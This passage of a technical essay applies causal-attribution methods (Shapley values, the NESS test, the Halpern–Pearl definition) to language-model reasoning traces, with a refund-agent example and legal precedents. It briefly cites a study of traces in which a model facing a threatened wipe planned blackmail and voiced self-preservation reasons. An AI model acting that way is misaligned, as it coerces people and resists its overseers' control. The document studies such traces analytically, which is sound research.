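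He planted known causes in 545 episodes and surrounded them with harmless faults. In 70 episodes, two faults were each enough to cause the loss. Repairing one message at a time identified a true cause in none of these 70, while repairing messages jointly identified one in all of them. The first result follows from how he built the episodes, since after any single repair the other fault still caused the loss. Simply picking the earliest late or missing message as the cause was right, by luck, in 53% of the 70 episodes.

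Sharma used two joint methods: Shapley values over the messages, and a search for a "minimal sufficient set". The search tries single repairs first, then pairs, then groups of three, until the loss disappears. On a separate set of 320 episodes without planted causes, the search took 2.3 replays per episode on average, while the Shapley values took 280.1. No episode needed a group larger than two.

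The name of that set is easy to misread. It is sufficient for removing the loss, whereas the NESS test concerns sets of conditions sufficient for producing the outcome. Provided that no fault cancels another, a joint repair works only if it includes at least one member of every set of faults that would have caused the loss. The two kinds of set can therefore look quite different:

| Structure | Sets sufficient to cause the loss | Smallest repair |
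|---|---|---|
| Either fault is enough | {first fault} and {second fault} | Both faults |
| Both faults are needed | {first fault, second fault} | Either fault |

When a loss requires both faults, the search stops after finding one of them. That is enough for an engineer who only wants to prevent the loss, but it leaves the list of causes incomplete. The repair set can also include events that did not cause the loss. Saving the bottle from Suzy and Billy would require stopping both throws, although only Suzy's stone hit it.

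An equal Shapley split doesn't show whether two faults were both needed to cause a loss or were each enough alone. In one of Sharma's episodes, an agent lost $28.00 after a settlement message went missing and another message reached the bank feed out of order. The loss required both faults, so repairing either one would have prevented it. Each fault received a Shapley value of $14.00, but they would have received the same values if either fault alone had been enough to cause the whole loss.

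Overdetermination was fairly rare when Sharma did not deliberately introduce it. In 5.6% of episodes with a loss due to message faults, each repair scored zero on its own, although the faults together had an effect. In 27.8%, the scores for individual repairs did not add up to the total. These rates depend on his simulator. It is also uncertain whether the findings apply to reasoning steps, because a repaired message stays repaired in the replay, whereas a language model can write a deleted idea again.

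Testing a language-model agent also requires a looser definition of success, because removing the right group of steps lowers the refund rate to 0.10, not to zero. The investigator should decide beforehand how large a drop counts as success. Otherwise she can keep adding steps to the group until she gets a good result by chance.

### Choosing which groups to test

A trace of 144 sentences has far too many subsets to test. The most helpful simplification is to treat all statements of one idea as a single unit. The search becomes manageable if the investigator can reduce the trace to six ideas that might have led to the refund, such as the loyalty exemption, a faulty product or a fear of losing the customer.

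| Largest group tested | Groups among 144 sentences | Groups among 6 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| One | 144 | 6 |
| Two | 10,440 | 21 |
| Three | 497,784 | 41 |
| Any size | about 2 × 10⁴³ | 63 |

About ten rollouts per group are enough to detect an effect as large as 0.85, so testing all 41 groups of up to three ideas would take roughly 400 rollouts, plus the work of keeping the ideas out. She can save more rollouts by testing small groups first and stopping when the refund rate falls, as Sharma's search does. But to find every cause, she would need to test the remaining groups too.

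Other researchers also use larger units to reduce the computation Shapley values require. *SalaMAnder* (2025) scores whole mathematical expressions instead of tokens and samples groups of each size. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first finds the training examples that matter and then searches only the reasoning steps inside them. An investigator could similarly test whole paragraphs of a trace and then the sentences in the paragraphs that matter. But in the OR case, if the two statements are in different paragraphs, removing either paragraph alone has no effect, so she needs to test pairs of paragraphs before ruling any out.

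Sampling pairs at random takes little compute but is unlikely to find the right one. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* removes each unit once and, in an enhanced version, also removes an equal number of random pairs. For 144 units, it tests 144 of 10,296 possible pairs, so the chance of testing sentences 3 and 8 together is about 1.4%. The method then fits an additive model, which can't represent a pair whose members matter only when both are missing. The method also measures how probable the recorded text remains after each removal, so it can't detect whether the language model would regenerate what was removed.

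Greedy deletion with several random orders looks more promising. For a prefix of 20 steps, it needs at most about 210 tests, while testing every subset would take more than a million. In the results above, random order gave cores within about four percentage points of those from the internal measure, which requires access to the model's workings. If some orders keep sentence 3 and others keep sentence 8, the two steps can replace each other, and the investigator can test that pair directly.

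She can check any ranking by deleting the top-ranked steps one by one, without restoring any. *SkillShapley* (2026) does this for the written instructions that agents follow, and performance fell fastest when the researchers deleted blocks of instructions in order of their full Shapley values. In the OR case, the refund rate stays at 0.95 after the first deletion and drops to 0.10 after the second.

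### Shapley shares and causation

Leo Gao suggested Shapley values for reasoning traces in a 2023 post, *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*. A reader objected that they assume the contributors can join in any order, which seems wrong for text. The objection is partly a misunderstanding, because the orders concern which sentences the investigator includes, and each sentence can keep its place in the text. But it does point to a real gap. The investigator controls both sentences directly, so each gets 0.425 whether one leads to the other or the two are independent.

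One variant, the asymmetric Shapley value, counts only the orders that follow a known causal sequence. It would give sentence 3 the full 0.85 and sentence 8 nothing, which is reasonable if sentence 3 produced sentence 8 but unfair if the two were independent. Sharma avoids this variant, citing earlier work in which it gave counterintuitive results outside a restricted class of models.

The shares also depend on what the investigator counts as a step. The exemption idea gets 0.85 if it is counted as one step. If each sentence that states it is counted separately, each gets 0.425 when there are two and 0.17 when there are five. A small share may therefore mean only that the agent repeated itself. A share of zero, like a single-step score of zero, can also result from opposite effects that cancel.

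A step can get a positive share without having contributed to the decision in the recorded run. Suppose the agent decided on the refund in sentence 7 because of sentence 3, then repeated the exemption in sentence 8 as an afterthought. If sentence 3 had been missing, the agent would have decided on the refund because of sentence 8, so the refund rates are those of the OR case and sentence 8 still gets 0.425. By the same arithmetic, Billy would get half the credit for breaking the bottle. The rates show what each combination of steps would have led to, but the investigator also needs to know which steps the agent had relied on by the time it made its decision.

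## Applying the NESS test to a reasoning trace

Shapley values give equal shares to sentence 3 and the afterthought in sentence 8, although only sentence 3 led to the decision. The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test can distinguish them, but most of the difficulty in applying it is deciding what counts as "sufficient".

### Merged fires and the origin of the test

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), two fires that started independently destroyed the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota court upheld the railway's liability because its fire was a material element in the destruction. Wright and Puppe (2016) point out in *Causation* that the court did not require proof that each fire was enough alone, and they doubt that anyone could have supplied it. Lawyers still usually cite the case as an example of two fires that were each sufficient.

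The legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré argued in 1959 that a condition in such cases can be necessary in the limited sense that it completes a set of jointly sufficient conditions. This extended John Stuart Mill's view that a cause is really a whole set of conditions, from which people pick out the one or two that interest them.

In 1965, the philosopher John Mackie proposed the INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) uses his example of a short circuit that burns down a house. The short circuit needed other conditions, such as something to burn, but those conditions would not have been enough without it. The whole set was sufficient but unnecessary, because a fire could have started in some other way.

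Mackie used this idea to describe general causal laws and kept the but-for test for particular events. In *Causation in Tort Law*, Wright (1985) applied the weaker kind of necessity to particular events, as Hart and Honoré had, and named it the NESS test. Puppe had published much the same test in German in 1980 without knowing of their work.

If two fires merge and burn down a house, one sufficient set contains the first fire, dry fuel, oxygen and a house to burn. The set is not sufficient without the first fire, so that fire is a cause. The second fire is a cause for the same reason. But if the first fire had destroyed the house before the second one arrived, the second fire's set would have lacked a house to burn.

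Some lawyers try to preserve the but-for test by describing the outcome in more detail, for example as destruction by two fires. Wright and Puppe object that this could make anything mentioned in the description a cause, even a victim's hat. The problem would be severe for a language model, because changing almost any sentence in its reasoning can alter the wording of what follows. Another approach is to remove all the candidate causes together, but this treats Suzy's and Billy's throws alike.

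### How courts treat multiple sufficient causes

The American Law Institute's Restatements are influential summaries of American common law. Under §27 of the third Restatement of Torts (2010), each of several acts is a factual cause if, without the others, it would have been a but-for cause at the same time. Sebok (2024) says that this firmly supports *Anderson*. Section 27 does not cover how to divide liability between the causes. Sebok explains in *Damages* that a separate section on remedies covers this.

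The comments to §27 rely on the NESS test, but Wright and Puppe argue that §27's wording fails to capture the test because it would also cover preempted causes. In the original refund case, the agent was ready to reach the exemption idea later if sentence 3 had not stated it. Without sentence 3, that readiness would have been a but-for cause of the refund. Section 27 would therefore make the readiness a cause of the recorded refund, even though it was never triggered, unless the phrase "at the same time" excludes it.

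The Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health-law centre at Harvard, reported that critics were urging the Institute to abandon the rule. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), available on FindLaw, the highest court in Massachusetts adopted the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. The court dropped the "substantial factor" test as unnecessarily confusing, even in cases with multiple sufficient causes.

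In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that sets a 20-year minimum sentence for supplying a drug if death "results from" its use. The drug Burrage supplied contributed to a user's death but was not a but-for cause of it. According to SCOTUSblog's summary (2014), the Court held unanimously that the longer sentence requires but-for causation, at least when the drug was not independently sufficient to cause the death. The decision therefore leaves open the case of two fires that were each sufficient alone.

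Suppose the agent needs any two of three reasons to issue a refund, and it writes down all three. No single reason is a but-for cause, and none would have been enough alone, so none would count as a cause under the rule in *Burrage*. All three pass the NESS test, because each is a necessary part of a sufficient pair. Wright and Puppe make the same argument about three votes for a decision that needed only two.

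*Burrage* interprets the words of one criminal statute, so it is weak evidence about causation in general. In *Paroline v. United States*, also from 2014, the same Court found that each person who possessed images of a child's abuse was a cause of her resulting losses. Wright and Puppe regard this as NESS reasoning that the Court did not express clearly. Wright (2023), in *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton*, reports that the highest courts in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States increasingly use the test. However, he is its leading advocate, and he and Puppe concede that most courts still rely on phrases such as "substantial factor" without explaining them.

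### Stating the test for the refund trace

*X* is a NESS cause of *Y* if there is a set S of conditions such that:

1. S includes *X*, and every condition in S actually held.
2. S is sufficient for *Y*.
3. S without *X* is not sufficient for *Y*.

The original refund case, in which only sentence 3 states the exemption idea, needs four variables. Each is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it is false:

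- E: the agent states the idea early, in sentence 3.
- B: the agent is disposed to reach the idea anyway.
- L: the idea regenerates in a later sentence.
- A: the agent issues the refund.

The equations are:

L = B and not E

A = E or L

These are the earlier preemption equations, with E and A in place of S and R and the agent's disposition as a separate variable. In the recorded run, E = 1 and B = 1, so L = 0 and A = 1.

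E passes the test. The set containing only E = 1 guarantees the refund, but the empty set does not, because there would be no refund if E and B were both 0.

B also passes the test if "sufficient" means only that the refund follows logically from the equations. If B = 1, either sentence 3 states the idea or the agent reaches it later, and the refund follows in both cases. The set containing only B = 1 is therefore sufficient, even though the backup never operated.

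In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern argues that the NESS test looks formal but lacks a definition of "sufficient". In his example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Wright says the poison is not a cause because its sufficient set must include Pamela being alive when it takes effect, and she was not. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking are sufficient for her death without this condition, because either she is alive when the poison takes effect and it kills her, or she is already dead.

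### Tracing the path that operated

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) proposes a repair that uses structural equations. Beckers rejects three earlier formalizations, including one by Halpern. In one example, a supervisor shoots a victim because a trainee assassin failed to fire. Halpern's version does not count the supervisor's shot as a cause, even though the victim would have lived without it.

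Beckers begins with direct sufficiency, which concerns only the equation for the outcome. A set of conditions is directly sufficient for A = 1 if that equation gives 1 whatever values the other variables take, even values they would not take naturally. A direct cause is a necessary element of a directly sufficient set. A condition is an indirect cause only if a chain of direct causes links it to the outcome and every variable in the chain has its actual value.

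E = 1 is a direct cause of the refund because, with E = 1, the equation for A gives 1 whether L is 0 or 1. B does not appear in that equation, so if E and L are both 0, there is no refund even when B = 1. B could therefore cause the refund only through L = 1, but L was 0 in the recorded run, so B fails the NESS test. The Halpern–Pearl definition also counts E as a cause, though by a different method.

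Chaining causes together creates a new problem, because a step can pass the test without making any real difference. Suppose that in another run the agent doubts whether the customer is exempt, looks up her account, sees that she has been a customer for nine years, and issues the refund. Without the doubt, it would have issued the refund immediately. The doubt passes the chained test because it led to the look-up, which led to the refund, but it seems wrong to say that the doubt caused the refund.

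To exclude such cases, Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier added the counterfactual condition that a NESS cause of an outcome counts as a cause only if its alternative would not also have been a NESS cause of that outcome. This condition excludes the doubt, because its absence would also have led to the refund. But it also excludes sentence 3. E = 0 would have allowed L to become 1, and L would have produced the refund, so E = 0 would also have been a NESS cause of the refund.

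Under Beckers's newer condition, a NESS cause qualifies unless its alternative would have caused the outcome along a route that used only variables from the actual route. Stating the idea in sentence 3 (E) led directly to the refund, whereas omitting it would have led to the refund through the look-up (L). E passes because L is not on the actual route. The doubt still fails because it led to the refund through the look-up, and its absence would have led there directly.

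The condition also helps with the rollouts in which the investigator removes sentence 3 and the idea returns. Under the chained test alone, the idea's absence from sentence 3 would be a cause of the refund in those rollouts, because it allowed L to happen. In the bottle example, the same test implies that Suzy's failure to throw caused the bottle to shatter. Beckers calls that result unacceptable, and his condition avoids it.

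This success depends on how finely the investigator divides the trace. Suppose she adds a variable for an intermediate sentence through which sentence 3 leads to the refund, while L still depends directly on sentence 3. The stated idea now leads to the refund through the intermediate sentence, and its absence leads to the refund through L. Neither route contains the other, so the absence of the idea again counts as a cause in the removal rollouts. The result for sentence 3 in the recorded run stays the same.

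### Two statements of the same idea

For two independent statements, sentence 3 no longer prevents the later one, so the equation for L becomes:

L = B

In the recorded run, E, B, L and A are all 1. E = 1 and L = 1 are each directly sufficient for the refund, so both statements pass the NESS test. The disposition B also passes, because in this run it did lead to the later statement, L.

The afterthought in sentence 8, by contrast, could have led to the refund only through a later decision, which the agent did not make because it had already decided in sentence 7. Sentence 8 is in the same position as B in the original case, although it is present in the text.

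| Case and condition | But-for test | NESS with logical sufficiency | NESS along the actual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption: sentence 3 (E) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Preemption: disposition (B) | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Independent repetition: sentence 3 (E) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Independent repetition: later statement (L) | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Afterthought: sentence 3 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
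| Afterthought: sentence 8 | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Both statements also pass the test if sentence 3 produced the later statement and the later statement helped bring about the refund. Sentence 3 is then a cause of both the later statement and the refund. The investigator can't learn this from the two verdicts on the refund, so she still has to resample from sentence 3 and see whether the later statement disappears.

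### Choosing a threshold and a list of conditions

A language model's action is rarely certain, so the investigator needs a threshold for "sufficient", such as a refund rate of at least 90%. She also has to decide what to do with the rest of the trace while she measures that rate.

| Treatment of later text | Refund rate with sentence 3 | Refund rate without sentence 3 | Thresholds at which sentence 3 passes |
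|---|---|---|---|
| The idea may regenerate | 0.95 | 0.9075 | Above 0.9075, up to 0.95 |
| The idea stays out of later sentences | 0.95 | 0.10 | Above 0.10, up to 0.95 |

If the idea can regenerate, sentence 3 fails the NESS test at a threshold of 90%, because the rest of the run is sufficient without it. Direct sufficiency avoids this because it must hold for every setting of the other variables, including L = 0. With direct sufficiency, almost any reasonable threshold gives the same verdict. She should still choose the threshold before seeing the results and report whether nearby values would change the verdict.

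A threshold for sufficiency is less reliable when applied separately to each link in a chain. If each link holds 95% of the time and the outcome requires every link, a chain of 14 links produces the outcome only about 49% of the time. Every link passes a 90% threshold, but the first step is far from sufficient for the last. For a long agent run, an investigator should therefore also measure the effect of the whole chain.

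Next, the investigator has to decide which parts of the prompt count as conditions. Sentence 3 leads to a refund only if the customer has asked for one and the refund tool works. If she treats these facts as fixed background, the test can't identify them as causes. If she includes a variable for the line in the record about the customer's nine years with the shop, the test may identify that line as a cause of sentence 3 and, through it, of the refund. It makes sense to include the parts of the prompt that the shop could change. In the blackmail scenario, it would be a mistake to leave the threat of the wipe in the background and then conclude that only the written plan mattered.

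The list of background conditions could be endless. Halpern asks whether the set for Pamela's death must include the facts that she was not immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote. He recommends fixing the variables and their possible values in advance. For a trace, the investigator could include the absence of an event only if that event occurs in a reasonable share of rollouts. In the earlier example, the agent opened the policy page in 10% of rollouts, so the fact that it did not open the page in the recorded run would be worth including.

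An irrelevant condition can also pass the NESS test through a trick of logic. Sentence 1 of the trace only restates the order number. Consider the statement "either sentence 1 does not restate the order number, or sentence 3 states the exemption". It is true, and together with the fact that sentence 1 does restate the number, it implies that sentence 3 states the exemption. Neither the statement nor the fact is sufficient for the refund alone, so sentence 1 appears to be a necessary element of a sufficient set. Fumerton and Kress construct the same puzzle with a blue shirt and a house fire. The investigator can prevent this by admitting only simple conditions, each giving the value of one variable.

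### Circularity

Fumerton and Kress also argue that Wright faces a dilemma. In their example, a ship can't reach port because a bridge has collapsed across the river, and a second bridge further along has collapsed too. Given the laws of nature, the second collapse is enough to guarantee that the ship will not arrive, so it passes the NESS test even though the ship never reached the second bridge. Wright can exclude the second collapse by requiring causal sufficiency instead, but then he is defining causation in terms of causation.

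Wright replies that causal laws are empirical generalizations that run in one direction, from conditions to their consequence. A causal law applies only if all its conditions are met, and the second bridge can delay a ship only if the ship reaches it. His *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001) develops the distinction between causal sufficiency and merely analytical or empirical sufficiency. Beckers thinks structural equations can play the role of these laws, although Wright has told Beckers that he is sceptical of such formal accounts.

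The circularity seems to be a weakness if the aim is to explain what "cause" means to someone who lacks the concept. It matters much less to an investigator, who can estimate from rollouts how each part of the trace responds to changes and then use the test to classify what happened in one run. The accuracy of her classification will depend on the accuracy of those estimates.

### Too many causes

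Another objection is that too many conditions pass the test. If a railway switchman fails to prevent a collision, the fact that Bill Gates was not supervising him also passes, because the collision required that absence too. Wright accepts that there are many causes and relies on other legal rules to pick out those that matter, starting with whether the conduct was wrongful. Fumerton and Kress find this reasonable, since plenty of conditions still fail the test. An investigator can likewise concentrate on the causes that the developer or the shop could address.

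The NESS test is harder to apply when a weak cause accompanies a strong one. Halpern discusses a case of Wright's in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. The smaller discharge is neither necessary nor sufficient. Wright's method would describe the larger one as "at least 1 unit", which forms a sufficient set with the other 13, so both discharges are causes. Puppe rejects such descriptions when one actual condition was sufficient alone. For Halpern, whether the smaller discharge is a cause depends on whether the first defendant could have discharged less.

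Wright also has a simpler rule for decisions, under which information contributed if the person considered it and it counted in favour. A reasoning trace writes out the considerations, but a sentence can look like a reason without having counted. Macar and colleagues found that removing the self-preservation sentences from the blackmail traces made almost no difference, yet an investigator who relied on reading alone would probably conclude that those sentences met Wright's rule.

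### Causes that only raise the probability

The NESS test seems to presuppose that some conditions guarantee the outcome. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb that goes off when a radioactive atom decays, which might take minutes or thousands of years. If it destroys a house after five minutes, planting it was surely a cause, but nothing made the explosion certain. The but-for test gives the right result here, but it also fails if someone else had planted an ordinary bomb that would have destroyed the house ten minutes later.

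Wright replies that the world is at most partly random and that his account still applies to such a world. Puppe suggests that for processes such as the development of cancer, a condition should count if it raised the probability of the outcome. Wright objects that this would turn anything that increased a risk into a cause of the actual harm. A fixed threshold for sufficiency partly avoids this problem, because a step that raised the refund rate only from 10% to 15% would not meet a 90% threshold.

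If the investigator has a record of the agent's random draws, they can avoid a threshold by including the draws among the conditions. In the earlier example, the agent issues the refund if its draw *v* is below 0.95 when the trace contains the idea, or below 0.10 when it does not. Suppose *v* was 0.5. The draw and sentence 3 together guarantee the refund, but the draw alone does not, so sentence 3 passes the test.

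If *v* was 0.05, as in about 11% of recorded refunds, the draw alone was sufficient. Wright's method would still seem to count sentence 3 as a cause, since the investigator could describe the draw as "below 0.95", while Puppe's stricter approach would not. The rollouts can't settle this disagreement, but sentence 3 passes the test under both approaches in the remaining 89% of recorded refunds.

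## Applying the Halpern–Pearl definition to a reasoning trace

The NESS test checks whether the exemption idea belonged to a set of conditions that was enough for the refund. The definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl is closer to the but-for test. Under it, the idea caused the refund if, with certain other facts held fixed, the refund would not have happened without the idea. Halpern and Pearl published one version in 2001 and another in 2005, and Halpern published a third in 2015. The versions differ in which facts an investigator may hold fixed, and at what values.

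### Three conditions and three versions

The definition applies to a particular run of a structural causal model. X = x is a cause of Y = y in that run if:

1. X = x and Y = y both happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables, with values w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that holding W at w and setting X to x′ changes the outcome. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] gives Y ≠ y.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

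X can stand for several variables at once, so the definition needs the third condition to exclude irrelevant ones. Halpern points out that without it, dropping a cigarette and sneezing could together count as a cause of a fire. The variables in W are the witness. If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is a cause in all three versions.

The second condition admits too many causes if w can be anything. Billy's throw would count as a cause of the broken bottle, because when Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks only if Billy throws. Each version of the definition therefore restricts the choice of w.

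| Version | Values allowed for the witness | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Any | [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] gives Y = y |
| 2005 | Any | [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z] gives Y = y |
| 2015 ("modified") | Only the values from the actual run | None |

Here Z′ is any selection of the variables outside W, z is their actual values, and W′ is any selection from W. Under the 2001 requirement, the cause must still be enough for the outcome in the imagined circumstances, even if some variables outside the witness are reset to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because his stone did not actually hit the bottle, and if it still doesn't hit in the world without Suzy's throw, the bottle survives.

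The 2005 version deals with a case in which one person loads a gun for a second, who doesn't fire it, while a third loads and fires his own gun and kills a prisoner. The 2001 version counts the first person's loading as a cause, because the death depends on it if the second person fires and the third does not. The 2005 version doesn't count it, because it also considers what happens if only the third person's shot is removed. The second person still doesn't fire, so the prisoner lives even though the gun is loaded.

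In 2015, Halpern modified the definition so that the investigator can hold variables only at their actual values. This makes the further requirement unnecessary and removes some strange results. For example, if a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the earlier versions don't count the two losing votes as causes of the win. But they do count them if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, because eight of the winner's supporters could have switched to the third candidate and made the race close. The modified version is the strictest of the three, since anything that is part of a cause under it is a cause under the other two.

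### Holding the backup at its actual value

Suzy's throw shows how a witness handles preemption. The model must include a variable for whether Billy's stone hits the bottle, and in the actual run his stone does not hit it. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle survives. No fact that could be held fixed makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's stone breaks the bottle whether or not he throws.

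The argument depends on a variable that records which of the two did the damage. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* compares this variable to courtroom evidence that a bullet entered from the left, when the other suspect's shot would have entered from the right.

*Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) applies the modified version to a network of arguments that attack and defend one another, which is closer to a reasoning trace. In its example, argument α defends a conclusion and also defeats another argument, ε, through which a third argument, β, would otherwise have defended the same conclusion. Rejecting α revives ε, so β's defence takes over and the conclusion stands. But if ε stays rejected, as it actually was, rejecting α makes the conclusion fall too. α had been blocking the defence that would replace it, just as sentence 3 does in the refund trace.

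In the equations for that trace, E is the early statement in sentence 3, B the agent's disposition to reach the idea anyway, L a later statement and A the refund:

L = B and not E

A = E or L

Setting E to 0 makes L equal to 1, so the refund still goes through. Holding L at its actual value of 0 as well prevents it:

[E ← 0, L ← 0] gives A = 0

Sentence 3 is therefore a cause under all three versions, although it fails the but-for test. The disposition is not a cause, because E = 1 guarantees the refund whatever B is. It isn't part of a joint cause with sentence 3 either, because sentence 3 is a cause by itself and the third condition doesn't allow a cause to include unnecessary variables.

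### When the recorded trace repeats the idea

If the later statement arises independently, L = B and all four variables equal 1. Holding L at its actual value now keeps the refund in place when E is set to 0. Under the modified version, neither statement alone is a cause, but setting both to 0 prevents the refund, so E = 1 and L = 1 are jointly a cause. E = 1 and B = 1 are another joint cause, since removing the disposition also removes the later statement. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each statement is a cause, because its effect can be tested with the other statement set to 0.

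Halpern treats this difference as partly a matter of vocabulary, because what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his modified version. The modified version has the advantage of distinguishing cases where each of two statements was enough on its own from cases where both were needed. The earlier versions describe these cases in the same way.

The versions differ more seriously on a chain, in which sentence 3 produces the later statement (L = E) and either one is enough for the refund. Sentence 3 is a but-for cause. The later statement is a cause under the earlier versions, but under the modified version it is not even part of one. Removing it alone doesn't change the refund while sentence 3 is present, and any set containing both would fail the third condition. This result does not show that the later statement played no role. It is a cause under the NESS test, and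 it may well have carried the idea to the decision.

The afterthought in sentence 8 is easier to analyze. Without sentence 3, sentence 8 would have led to a new decision, but the recorded run contains no such decision, so the investigator can hold it absent. Removing sentence 3 then prevents the refund, while removing sentence 8 never does. Under all three versions of the definition, only sentence 3 is a cause.

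### Witnesses and whole-trace removal

Holding L at 0 means stopping the model from restating the idea after sentence 3 while the rest of the trace can still change. Whole-trace removal is meant to do the same, so a large fall in the refund rate under that method is evidence that sentence 3 was a cause in the Halpern–Pearl sense. This link is an inference from the equations, as Halpern's own examples are about stones, fires and votes, not reasoning traces.

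The Halpern–Pearl definition helps explain why the methods in earlier sections disagree about sentence 3. They all change that sentence, but each uses a different witness. The refund rates below come from the policy-page example, on the assumption that sentence 7, "the refund can go ahead", always leads to a refund.

| Method | What stays as it was after sentence 3 | Refund rate without sentence 3 |
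|---|---|---|
| Single-step resampling | Nothing | 0.91 |
| Deletion from the finished trace | Every later sentence | 1 |
| Whole-trace removal by blocking | The absence of the idea | 0.36 |

The definition requires only that some witness work, so a test that fails with an empty witness, or with all the later text as the witness, doesn't rule out sentence 3 as a cause. Filtering fits the definition less well than blocking, because the investigator imposes a witness, whereas filtering only selects rollouts in which the idea happened not to appear.

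Whole-trace removal and the definition can give different results if a different backup reason takes over. Suppose that when the investigator blocks the exemption idea, the agent sometimes refunds the customer because it decides that the product may be faulty, a thought that is absent from the recorded trace. Whole-trace removal allows this thought and counts the resulting refund as evidence that the exemption idea mattered less. The definition lets her block this thought too, because its absence is also a fact about the recorded run. Sentence 3 could therefore be a cause even if removing the exemption idea hardly changes the refund rate. The investigator can look for such cases by reading the blocked rollouts that still end in a refund and noting reasons that the recorded trace lacks.

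The modified and earlier versions also differ when the recorded trace repeats the idea. Whole-trace removal then changes L from 1 to 0, so under the modified version L is no longer a witness and becomes part of the candidate cause. A fall in the refund rate then supports the claim that the two statements were jointly a cause, whereas under the earlier versions it is evidence about each statement individually.

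In the afterthought case, the refund rate also falls, although sentence 8 contributed nothing. To distinguish this case, the investigator can keep sentence 8, remove sentence 3, and block any decision after sentence 8 that is not in the recorded trace. If the agent no longer issues the refund, sentence 3 was a cause of it without any contribution from sentence 8. If the agent still reaches its original decision in sentence 7, something else before sentence 7 was enough to produce that decision.

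### Degree of responsibility

A verdict of "cause" doesn't distinguish one voter in an 11–0 election from one in a 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore define a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the candidate. In the 11–0 election, five other votes must change before any one vote is decisive, so each winning voter has a degree of 1/6. In the 6–5 election, each winning voter has a degree of 1. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

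For sentence 3 in the original refund case, the witness sets L to 0, which is its actual value. Nothing else has to change, so *k* = 0 and the degree is 1. With two independent statements, one must be removed before the other becomes decisive, so *k* = 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. The table uses the earlier versions of the definition, for which Chockler and Halpern devised the measure.

| Case | Sentence 3 | Other statement or step |
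|---|---|---|
| Preemption | 1 | No other statement in the trace |
| Two independent statements, either enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two different steps, both needed | 1 | 1 |
| Chain | 1 | 1/2 |
| Afterthought in sentence 8 | 1 | 0 |

Each step had a Shapley value of 0.425 whether one was enough or both were needed, and so did the afterthought. Degrees of responsibility distinguish all three cases, but they don't measure the size of the effect. A sentence that raised the chance of a refund from 10% to 95% gets a degree of 1, and so might one that raised it from 90% to 95%, depending on how the investigator rounds the probabilities to write the equations. She should also report the refund rates.

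*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* calls the formula naive and mentions 1/2ᵏ as an alternative. With five independent statements of the exemption, each would get a responsibility of 1/16 instead of 1/5. The paper also cites experiments in which people judged responsibility in roughly this way, and later ones suggesting that people also consider how many different changes would make a person's action decisive.

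Even the degree of 1 for preemption is open to dispute. The same paper gives Suzy a degree of 1 only if the investigator may consider a world in which Billy throws and misses. If that world is too far-fetched, the investigator has to suppose that Billy didn't throw, which changes one variable and lowers Suzy's degree to 1/2. For sentence 3, the corresponding world is one in which the agent is disposed to return to the exemption idea but never does. If the investigator rules out that world, she has to change B instead, and the degree for sentence 3 also drops to 1/2.

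### The cost of finding a witness

When the equations are known, checking a proposed witness takes one calculation, but finding one can mean searching every subset of the other variables. Halpern shows that, under the modified version, deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time in every case. For a joint cause, the third condition also requires showing that no smaller part has a witness.

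The earlier versions are harder in general. For the 2001 version, the problem is NP-complete if every variable has two values, but it is in a higher complexity class if variables can take more. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) proves that the small repair made in 2005 made the problem harder still.

*Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) finds that the modified version takes only polynomial time in fault trees, which are engineers' diagrams of how component failures combine to bring down a system. The other two versions remain NP-complete. The modified version is probably easier there because standard fault trees use only AND and OR, so removing one failure can never switch another on, and there are no backups for a witness to hold off. In regeneration, removing one event does switch another on, through the "not"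 in the equation for L, so the result doesn't cover a trace with preemption.

For a language model, each check also needs rollouts. Twenty later sentences have about a million subsets, so at ten rollouts per subset, the search would take more than ten million rollouts. If the investigator groups the trace into six ideas and tests one of them, the other five give 32 possible witnesses, and the search takes about 320 rollouts. Choosing the variables well provides most of the saving, and the choice also affects the verdict.

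### Verdicts that depend on the variables

If the investigator leaves L out of the preemption model, the refund equation becomes A = E or B. E and B then play identical roles, so the definition no longer distinguishes the sentence that led to the refund from the disposition that never operated. She is justified in including L because she can see in the trace that no later sentence states the idea.

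Adding variables can change a verdict too. Take the two independent statements again and add a variable V for "the refund rests on the later statement alone":

V = L and not E

A = E or V

The refund still happens in the same circumstances as before. But V is 0 in the recorded run, and if the investigator holds V at 0 and removes sentence 3, the refund does not happen. Sentence 3 is now a cause by itself, and the later statement is not part of any cause. Adding a matching variable for each way the refund could come about makes each statement a cause by itself.

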